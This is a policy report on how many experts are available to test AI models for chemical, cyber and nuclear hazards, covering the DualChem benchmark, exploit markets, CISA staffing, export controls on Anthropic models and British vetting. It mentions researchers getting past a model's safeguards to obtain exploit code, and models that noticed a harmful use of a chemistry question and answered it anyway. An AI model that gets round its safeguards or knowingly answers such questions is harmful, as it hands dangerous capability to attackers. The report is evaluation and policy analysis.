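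The OPCW also relies on designated laboratories around the world to analyse samples from inspections and suspected attacks. Aberdeen, Livermore and Porton Down have all served in this role. To identify an unknown substance with confidence, chemists often have to make a reference sample and compare the two. These laboratories therefore maintain both synthesis and detection skills, the combination an AI test most needs. Many of their chemists are not American, so they could generally help only with unclassified tests.

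The network also provides an outside check on skill that the other hazard domains lack, because a laboratory has to keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests to remain designated. The results could reveal whether staff losses had seriously weakened a laboratory's analytical work, but not whether the remaining chemists had any time to assess AI models.

The evidence suggests that the destruction plants' workforce dispersed and that Aberdeen lost some expertise. The plants were temporary, and their closure mainly affected the skills that AI tests need least. Fewer people left Aberdeen, but their departure may matter more because they were experienced and the centre's knowledge of chemical agents is hard to find elsewhere.

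### DualChem

Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on October 28, 2026. It was the first product of a research agreement Scale signed with CAISSI in February 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory work such as designing molecules, making them and purifying them. The questions are meant to be ambiguous, so that the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains how Scale divided the work:

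| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the scope and the categories of question | Scale, with advice from CAISSI and US government experts |
| Writing the questions | Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees |
| Reviewing the questions | Evaluators with PhD-level expertise |

Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. The company also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. How much of that gain is uplift in the strict sense depends on what other tools, such as web search, the unaided group could use.

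The assisted graduates did about as well as the average model alone, and clearly worse than the best one. They may have mostly accepted the model's answers without being able to improve on them, as some users of Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's tests.

Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that this was the most surprising result. The models' risk severity ratings also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. A developer therefore can't safely use another model instead of chemists to decide which questions are dangerous.

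Scale has withheld the test data so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. Fenkell said that models tend to "overfit" to widely available tests, which means they learn the test without gaining the broader ability. Withholding the data does not mean the questions are classified, but it does prevent outside chemists from checking whether the questions are fair or the reference answers are right.

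Anyone can repeat a public test, but models may have seen the questions during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives results on WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions. The Beam model scored 62.4% and the best model in the comparison 78.2%, while guessing would score 25%. Beam's developers caution that a higher score does not by itself show that a model could help with a real chemical weapon.

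DualChem suggests there is no general shortage of chemists for unclassified tests. Scale found enough people to write and review 600 hard questions, and it mentions their degrees but no clearances. It may not have needed many people, since 30 chemists writing 20 questions each would be enough. Government experts, who are harder to get, only had to help decide what the test should cover.

Fenkell thinks Scale could "easily" repeat the process in any field the government cares about. That is plausible for other fields with many university-trained experts, although the first benchmark took 20 months from the agreement to publication. It is much less likely for nuclear weapons design because of its secrecy.

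The benchmark is also weaker evidence about chemical weapons specialists. It tests ambiguous laboratory chemistry, so people who have never worked with a nerve agent could write most of its questions. Judging a complete attack plan would also require people who know how agents behave outside the laboratory, and a company would have to turn to places like Aberdeen, Livermore and Porton Down to find them.

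## Where do offensive cyber specialists work?

Offensive cyber specialists work for intelligence agencies, military units, contractors, exploit brokers, security firms, AI developers or themselves. Unlike nuclear weapons designers, many of them learned their trade outside government and have never held a clearance. That makes them easier to recruit for unclassified tests but very hard to count.

Offensive cyber work involves three skills. The first is finding software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. The second is turning a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. An exploit for a flaw unknown to the maker is called a "zero-day" because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The third is running an operation, which means breaking into a real network and staying unnoticed long enough to achieve something. Few people are good at all three. Someone who has spent years studying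 phone software may never have broken into an office network, and a military operator may rely on tools that other people built.

Judging an AI model's cyber ability requires these skills because the model's output is easy to misread. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes a defect, a partial step towards an attack, a chain of such steps, and actual access to a system. A company that says its model found a thousand flaws may only be counting defects, and telling which of them could lead to access requires someone who has built exploits. An inexperienced tester can also dismiss a minor flaw that would be dangerous in combination with another.

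### Headcounts and pay

The public figures for government employers cover far more people than the specialists a test would need:

| Employer | Public headcount | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Classified; outside estimates usually range from 30,000 to 40,000 | All staff, including linguists, mathematicians and network defenders |
| US Cyber Command's Cyber Mission Force | About 6,200 posts in the 133 teams completed in 2018 | Attack, defence and support teams |
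| GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | About 7,000 in the early 2020s | All staff |
| National Cyber Force, run by GCHQ and the British military | About 3,000 planned by 2030 | Operators and support staff |

The Cyber Mission Force gives the most useful upper limit on the number of offensive cyber specialists in the US military. Of its original 133 teams, 68 defended military networks. The other 65 had roughly 3,500 posts, many of them for analysts and other support staff. The Pentagon has since planned 14 more teams. Posts are not always filled, and the people in them may not be able to find new software vulnerabilities.

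NSA and Cyber Command have the same head, and their AI work overlaps. In June 2026, NSA's AI Security Center was working on evaluations with CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), according to Horizon. It was also supplying expertise for a study of how to run commercial AI models on the most secret systems. Under NSPM-11, it may carry out red-team exercises with AI companies. This work is in addition to the new classified benchmark.

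No good headcount exists for offensive cyber specialists at private employers. Contractors build hacking tools for governments, and security firms attack their clients' networks with permission. Bug-bounty researchers report flaws to software makers for a reward. Bug-bounty platforms publish the number of registered accounts, but anyone can open one. AI developers hire from all these groups to test their models.

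Federal pay makes it hard for the US government to compete for offensive cyber specialists. The ordinary civil service scale stops at $197,200 in 2026. The Department of Homeland Security has had a separate system for cyber staff since 2021 that can pay more, in rare cases as much as the Vice President earns. The head of one exploit maker, Trenchant, earned more than $775,000 in 2024, about four times the ordinary ceiling. Trenchant's engineers may have earned much less, so this is only a rough sign of private-sector pay.

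### What an exploit sells for

Brokers buy zero-day exploits and resell them to governments and private organisations, typically without telling the software maker, SecurityWeek explains. Some publish the most they are willing to pay:

| Buyer | Highest advertised price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero, Russia | $20 million for some phone exploits | September 2023 |
| Crowdfense, United Arab Emirates | $7 million for iPhones | 2024 |
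| Zerodium, United States | $2.5 million for Android phones | 2023 |
| Apple, which fixes the flaws it buys | $2 million for an attack that needs no action by the user | October 2025 |

9to5Mac reported Crowdfense's iPhone offer, and Schneier (2025), in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, covered Apple's. These offers are weak evidence of what anyone is actually paid. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) sorts price claims by the quality of their evidence and lists Operation Zero's $20 million as an offer only. One of its better-supported prices, $900,000 for the tool the FBI used to unlock a terrorist's iPhone in 2016, is far lower. Public price lists can also be too low. Operation Zero's chief executive told TechCrunch that rivals' lists were outdated and that they were probably offering more.

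Crowdfense's budget is another reason to doubt that top prices are common. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* puts it at $30 million for the 2024 programme, enough for only four purchases at $7 million. The same survey found much lower prices for flaws in devices at the edge of a company's network, such as firewalls. State-backed hackers also use these flaws, so a low-priced flaw can still do harm.

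Court records from the Trenchant case show how a purchase works. According to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, the seller and the broker first sign a contract for one tool. The broker checks that the code works and makes an initial payment. Further payments follow if the tool keeps working, which may require the seller to update it after the software maker changes its product. One $500,000 contract consisted of an initial payment of $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. Another included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

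An advertised maximum is therefore very different from a salary. Ellis argues that a flaw has no fixed price, and that its value depends on the buyer:

*value = expected benefit to a particular buyer − costs of finding, combining and maintaining the flaws, risk of exposure, and loss of value over time*

The seller also risks finding nothing. In an invented example, a researcher has a 10% chance each year of completing an exploit worth $2 million. The expected income is $200,000 a year, close to the federal pay ceiling, but the researcher earns nothing in nine years out of ten. A skilled person might therefore prefer a government job or a security firm to selling exploits, even at these prices. An AI company that wants such a person for a month of testing has to beat their ordinary pay, which is far less than a broker's top price.

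### The Peter Williams case

Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the United States and its closest allies. It grew out of two Australian firms, and former intelligence officers had helped found one of them. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole eight of the company's tools and sold them to Operation Zero.

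That same month, the company learned that some of its code had reached a foreign broker, and it put Williams in charge of the person investigating the leak. Trenchant then fired another employee on suspicion of stealing exploits. Williams kept selling, and signed a new contract days before he met FBI agents about the case in 2025. He had copied the code from a network with no internet connection onto a portable drive.

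On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, Zetter reported in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on Williams's estimate of what two of the tools were worth.

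The US government also imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner on the day of the sentencing. The sanctions were the first use of a 2023 law against the theft of trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*.

The contracts promised Williams more than $4 million, or about $500,000 a tool, but he received only about $1.3 million. Zetter notes in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that his job paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period. He made less from the broker than from his salary even though he could steal finished exploits from a leading maker instead of spending years finding flaws. His largest known contract was for $2 million, a tenth of Operation Zero's advertised maximum.

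The case also shows how much dangerous cyber knowledge is unclassified. Williams's lawyer told the court that the tools were commercial products, not classified government ones, but prosecutors said they could give access to millions of computers and devices. An AI company faces a similar problem when its model produces a working exploit, because the testers then have something a broker might buy. Hiring people with intelligence backgrounds would not remove that risk, since Williams had one. One case cannot show how common such thefts are, but it is a good reason to limit how many testers can copy a model's most dangerous output.

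### CISA's lost staff

The staff of CISA, one of the three agencies behind the classified benchmark, shrank by about a third, from nearly 3,400 people to roughly 2,200, according to figures from Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, in Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, whose department includes CISA, said in June that the agency needed 2,800.

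In September, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said about 250 new hires were waiting for their clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). If all of them joined a staff of 2,200, the agency would still be 350 short of Mullin's target. It is unclear how many have started since. When Walkinshaw asked Mullin in November how many fully onboarded employees CISA had, Mullin could not give a number, but he insisted that the agency had "not missed a mission".

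Mullin's accounts of the gap differ. He also said in June that CISA was "about half-staffed", but 2,200 people would be 79% of the 2,800 he wanted. GAO may provide independent figures. Democratic lawmakers asked it in August to study the effects of the cuts, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

CISA's losses reduce the supply of offensive specialists by much less than a third, because its main job is defence. The loss of senior people may matter more for AI testing than the total number of departures. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that has criticised the cuts, says the administration forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. These officials would know which systems an attacker could damage most and whom to call at a power company. New hires with clearances can take years to build that knowledge.

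The Brennan Center says the NSA mostly escaped steep cuts but lost leaders in what it calls a politically motivated purge. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has only a few dozen staff, and Horizon reported in June that some of those who worked on AI had recently left. In late November, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a leadership vacuum in US cybersecurity as AI-powered threats grew.

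### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

CISA was missing from the announcement of the White House AI task force. The next day, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) identified a shortage of expertise as one of the group's main problems. A month later, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

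This worry is reasonable given who leads the task force. The director of national intelligence can call on NSA's technical staff, and the FTC knows how to investigate companies, but neither runs the defence of civilian networks. If an AI model finds a flaw in the software that controls water pumps, someone has to judge whether an attacker could use it at a real plant. CISA is the obvious agency to help because of its contacts with operators. The task force could still borrow CISA's staff without publicly naming the agency, but those staff are already stretched.

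### Is the scarcity easing?

Routine cyber tests need few specialists once they are built, because a computer can score them. In April 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that used practice systems. The model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises and completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

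A model's success in a simulated attack is hard to interpret. The simulated network had no active defenders, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected one. People who have run real operations can best judge that, but many of them work for the agencies and military units with the least time to spare. Test designers also need these specialists' help to build harder exercises as models complete the existing ones.

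When a model is tested on real software, specialists have to check the flaws it reports, because nobody planted them and there is no answer key. Anthropic asked professional security contractors to check 198 of Mythos Preview's flaw reports by hand that spring. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This suggests that a company can let the model do much of the first sorting and have experts check a sample. At two reports a day, one expert would need 99 working days to check 198 reports, and a team of five would need about four weeks.

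A sample can easily miss the one exceptional flaw among thousands of ordinary ones. The most original results also have the fewest people qualified to judge them. A good security engineer can confirm that a program crashes, but only a few mathematicians may be able to check a new attack on cryptography, such as the weaknesses announced in December.

AI also increases demand for the same experts to do urgent repairs elsewhere, which leaves them less time for evaluating models. Andersen said that infrastructure operators feared being "crushed and overwhelmed with vulnerabilities". Newsroom America linked many of the outages in November to companies and agencies rushing to fix weaknesses that AI tools had found.

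Exploit prices don't show whether skill is becoming less scarce. Top advertised prices rose in the early 2020s, and ForkLog attributes some of the pressure on older brokers to faster updates from Apple and Google, which made exploits obsolete sooner. Most of the published offers predate the strongest models of 2026. Ellis expects AI to shorten the useful life of flaws further by helping both attackers and defenders work faster. That could make each exploit less valuable but give exploit writers more work, since they would have to replace their tools more often.

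The shortage is probably manageable for unclassified tests, because companies can hire researchers without clearances and use them mainly for the hardest results. It is worse for the government's classified benchmark, which most of those researchers cannot work on. Horizon considers people who know both AI and cybersecurity extremely scarce, though it recruits for such jobs and so has an interest in saying so. It also encourages specialists in one field to learn the other. An experienced hacker could probably learn to test AI models in less than the 243 days it takes, on average, for a contractor to get a Top Secret clearance.

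## Which rules exclude foreign nationals?

Foreign nationals generally cannot get a US security clearance or a job at CAISI. Export rules exclude fewer people because they treat permanent residents like citizens and often let visa holders from friendly countries see the same material as their American colleagues. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from two Anthropic models.

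### How a conversation becomes an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, software and know-how that could also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. A company can break these rules without sending anything abroad, because telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology counts as a deemed export. To find out whether it needs a licence, the company has to answer five questions:

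1. Is the information "technology"? The term covers information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, in any form from blueprints to speech. A production method for a toxin qualifies. A model's score on a toxicology test does not, because nobody can make anything with it.
2. Is there a "release"? This happens when a foreign person learns the technology by inspecting something, reading about it or talking to someone who knows it. The mere chance to learn it is not enough, as BIS explained in a 2016 rule that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses.
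3. Is the recipient a "foreign person"? The term covers everyone except US citizens, permanent residents and protected people such as refugees.
4. Which country counts? The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer from India who later became a British citizen counts as British.
5. Does this technology need a licence for that country? BIS publishes a list of controlled items and a chart of countries. Know-how for a plant designed to make certain chemical weapons precursors, for example, needs a licence for most countries but generally not for close partners such as Britain. The strictest controls apply to every country. Most technology that is not on the list needs a licence only for embargoed countries or for a prohibited user or purpose.

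### Arms and nuclear technology

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data about military items, including chemical and biological agents adapted for war. Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations (10 CFR Part 810) controls help for foreign nuclear programmes, including know-how about reactors and uranium enrichment. Both define foreign nationals in much the same way as the EAR, but they treat nationality differently:

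| | EAR | ITAR | Part 810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | State | Energy |
| Main subject | Civilian technology with military uses | Military items | Civil nuclear technology |
| Role of nationality | The most recent citizenship or permanent residency decides | Every citizenship the person has ever held counts | Decides whether a general permission applies |
| When a foreign national needs approval | Depends on the technology and the country | Almost always | For sensitive technology such as enrichment, always; for ordinary reactor technology, only for some countries |

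ITAR approval is hardest to get for people with ties to China, Russia and other countries to which the United States refuses to sell arms. Since 2024, an exemption has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia share much military technology without individual licences. None of these export approvals gives anyone access to classified information, such as Restricted Data.

### Published information and unpublished results

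All three sets of rules exempt published information, so anyone may read a journal article or answer questions based on one. The EAR and Part 810 also exempt the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The EAR exemption applies only if the researchers have not accepted secrecy restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The ITAR exempts fundamental research only at US universities and colleges.

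These exemptions are a poor fit for hazard assessments. A company that tests its model's answers about weapons will usually keep the most dangerous ones secret, so those answers are neither published nor the product of open research. Publishing them would bring them under the EAR exemption but would also help the attackers the company worries about.

Keeping a result secret does not make it controlled, though. The exemption for published information does not cover the DualChem questions, because Scale AI has withheld them, but many probably contain no controlled technology, since they concern ordinary laboratory work.

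A model's answers are harder to classify. Information the model repeats from a textbook is already public, but a new production method it works out may be controlled. Someone has to read the answer to find out which it is, and if that reader is a foreign national, reading it could be an illegal release. A company can have specialists who are citizens or permanent residents screen the answers first, but this takes up more of their time.

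### A team of three

Suppose an AI company in California is testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The team consists of a US citizen, a permanent resident and a scientist on a work visa who used to be a Chinese citizen and is now Canadian. All three may see questions and answers that contain only published science. For controlled material, the rules differ:

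| Rule | Who may see the questions and answers | Who may use the unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| EAR | The citizen, the permanent resident and usually the visa holder, who counts as Canadian | All three, on BIS's traditional view that using a remote service is not an export |
| ITAR | The citizen and the permanent resident; the visa holder needs State Department approval | All three, unless its answers could contain military technical data |
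| Part 810, if the test were nuclear | The citizen, the permanent resident and, for some reactor technology, the visa holder | All three, unless its answers could contain controlled nuclear technology |
| Clearance rules, if the test were classified | The citizen, with a clearance and a need-to-know | The same person, on an approved system |
| Commerce order of June 12, 2026 | The order did not mention questions or individual answers | The citizen and the permanent resident |

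The visa holder's former citizenship makes no difference under the EAR but could be fatal to an ITAR application.

Handling a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is different from typing questions into the model. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that direct access to weights is probably a release of technology. Such a release does not always require a licence. The Trump administration stopped enforcing a 2025 rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models.

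The company also has to check its internal software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned employers that foreign staff might reach a controlled model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated agent that passes requests to it. US employment law generally forbids companies from avoiding these problems by hiring only citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. The export rules do not require it, because they also allow permanent residents access.

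### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

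On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to block access to the model for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Giving any of them access would require a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

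Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only routine abilities. When it repeated the Amazon work, older and weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from China.

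The government first eased the order on June 26, when a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

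Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and that CAISI was the part of the department responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings, unless the government was worried about what the model could do if its safeguards eventually failed.

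### Was using the model an export?

The June 12 letter was an "is informed" notice, a private message telling one company that it needs a licence. BIS has often sent such notices about semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal powers cited in the letter. One, a section of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the military intelligence concern but no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person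 worldwide.

Both powers concern exports, so the order also depended on whether a foreigner who uses a model receives an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software, a similar service, is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the agency lacked it.

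The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which can transfer some of the original's abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as a deemed export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By this reasoning, the order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic employees who handled the weights than for customers who typed in questions.

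No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The company argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control law and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

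Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also objected. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Testers should therefore plan for the possibility of another such order.

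### Did UK AISI lose access?

It is not publicly known whether UK AISI lost access to the two models in June. It had tested both before their release, as had the US government and private groups. On June 16, a British minister told the House of Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide but did not say whether the institute still had access (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Most of the institute's staff are presumably foreign nationals under US law, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them continue. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that British officials were asking Washington for an exemption at the time.

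For two weeks, Anthropic could not let its foreign employees use either model without a licence. Those two weeks covered most of the time the company spent building and checking its fix, so safety researchers on visas could not lawfully test it on the models it was meant for. The shutdown also affected parts of the NSA, although The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and other US agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

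UK AISI did miss out on pre-release access to models later in the year, when the export controls were no longer in force. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic launched the model on September 1 without giving the institute early access, though similar US organisations had it. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that a US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

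The administration had dropped that request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A government can therefore keep foreign testers out without using export law. An informal request may be enough when a company wants to stay on good terms with officials who recently shut down its product.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency waited longer than Britain for Mythos 5. It began testing the model only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is unclear how much of that delay the June order caused.

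### Clearances, CAISSI jobs and select agents

Executive Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, limits ordinary eligibility to US citizens. Naturalised citizens qualify, and a second nationality does not in itself disqualify someone, though investigators look closely at foreign ties.

The exception for non-citizens with special expertise covers only a specific project, and only information that the United States could release to the person's own country. For contractors' staff, it goes no higher than Secret and excludes Restricted Data and intelligence information. A foreign weapons physicist could not use it to check a model's answers against US warhead designs.

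CAISSI's citizenship rule also excludes permanent residents who could lawfully see export-controlled data, but the centre may be losing few recruits to the rule at present. At the end of September, none of the six teams listed on its careers page, including those for cyber and for chemistry and biology, was hiring.

The rules for dangerous pathogens are the most open. US law denies people access to select agents because of their nationality only if they come from a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, such as Iran, and are not permanent residents. It also bars anyone acting for such a country's government. A French or Chinese virologist on a visa can therefore work with Ebola virus but could not take a job at CAISSI writing questions about it.

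### Security against lost expertise

Nationality limits make the most sense for classified files and for models without safeguards, because one disloyal person could do lasting damage. A foreign government can threaten a scientist's relatives at home, and someone who leaks a secret and then leaves the country may be beyond the reach of American courts. Nationality is also much quicker to check than a person's whole history.

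Citizenship is a poor measure of loyalty. A ban on foreigners would have kept out Peter Williams, the Australian who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, but also the other Australians who helped build the company.

Excluding foreign nationals is likely to shrink the pool of AI specialists considerably, because so many researchers come from abroad. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth or so who worked at US institutions, only 37% had taken their first degree in the United States, and 38% in China. This is a rough guide to the foreign-born share, since people can move before university and the data are four years old.

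Many of these researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the number excluded depends on the rule. Among 100 such researchers, 63 have foreign first degrees. If 20 of the 63 are now citizens and 20 are permanent residents (both invented figures), a citizenship rule excludes 43 people and a rule like the June order excludes 23. Ordinary export controls exclude fewer still, because many technologies need no licence for friendly countries.

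The share of foreign nationals is probably lower among hazard-domain specialists, particularly in nuclear weapons, where excluding them is also harder to avoid because so much of the work is classified. For tests that require no secret information, a citizens-only rule excludes experts and adds little security.

Excluding foreign institutions also removes a second opinion on a model's safety. During the Lords debate, one peer said UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards on both Anthropic models before their launch. The minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested the models, but not that it had found these workarounds. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that Washington's volatile approach undermines AI safety work worldwide.

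The June 26 letter is a better template than the order it amended because it approved organisations by name and gave their foreign employees the same access as their colleagues. Commerce could approve evaluation teams this way before the next emergency, with individual checks on anyone who handles model weights or the most dangerous answers. This would also make sudden shutdowns less likely to interrupt tests. Anthropic may be able to apply a future order more selectively because, as HSF Kramer points out, its privacy policy now lets it collect users' citizenship. That would keep the models running for Americans, but foreign testers without advance approval would still lose access.

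## How do British vetting and allied clearances work?

The main hurdle for a British security clearance is usually how long someone has lived in the country, whereas a US clearance generally requires citizenship. Some foreign scientists can therefore do sensitive AI testing in Britain that they could not do in the United States. Neither country's clearance is automatically valid in the other. A British specialist can join a classified US test only if the US government agrees to release the information to Britain and the British government vouches for the specialist.

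### The British levels

Everyone who works for the British government first has to pass a baseline check of their identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. This check is not a clearance. *National security vetting*, the government's guide to the system, describes three main levels above it:

| Level | What it is for | Main checks | Normal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-terrorist check (CTC) | Work near public figures at risk, at certain sites, or with information useful to terrorists | Security questionnaire, full criminal record, MI5 records | After 10 years |
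| Security check (SC) | Regular access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret | The same, plus credit and financial history | After 10 years |
| Developed vetting (DV) | Regular access to Top Secret material | The same, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | After 7 years |

A few posts require enhanced versions of the security check or developed vetting.

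The developed vetting interview usually lasts about three hours and covers the applicant's whole life. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the official guidance for applicants, lists topics including family, finances, past drug use, foreign travel, hobbies and general political views. The interviewer wants to know whether anyone could bribe or blackmail the applicant. An embarrassing secret rarely matters in itself, but lying about it can lead to refusal. The published list of checks does not include a polygraph.

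As in the United States, applicants need an employer to sponsor them. The employer owns the clearance. The Cabinet Office's vetting service, United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), investigates the applicant, but the sponsoring department often makes the final decision.

Departments have had less freedom in these decisions since April 2026, when a dispute broke out over the vetting of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV's recommendations, and later extended the suspension to all departments until Sir Adrian Fulford finished a review of the system, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). A department may therefore be unable to hire a rare specialist with complicated foreign ties if UKSV advises against clearance.

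### Vetting times

UKSV aims to finish 85% of developed vetting cases within 95 days. In April 2022 it managed 7%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Requests for developed vetting had risen by 57% in 2021–22 as hiring recovered from the pandemic. UKSV had started that year with about a third fewer staff than it needed, and its old IT system kept breaking down. An attempt to replace the system had already failed, and the Cabinet Office wrote off £2.5 million.

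UKSV recovered partly by putting new applicants first. Their average wait for developed vetting fell from 177 days in April 2022 to 98 that November, while the average wait for renewals rose from 190 days to 255. UKSV also extended most clearances due for renewal by a year, although it and its customers recognised the security risks.

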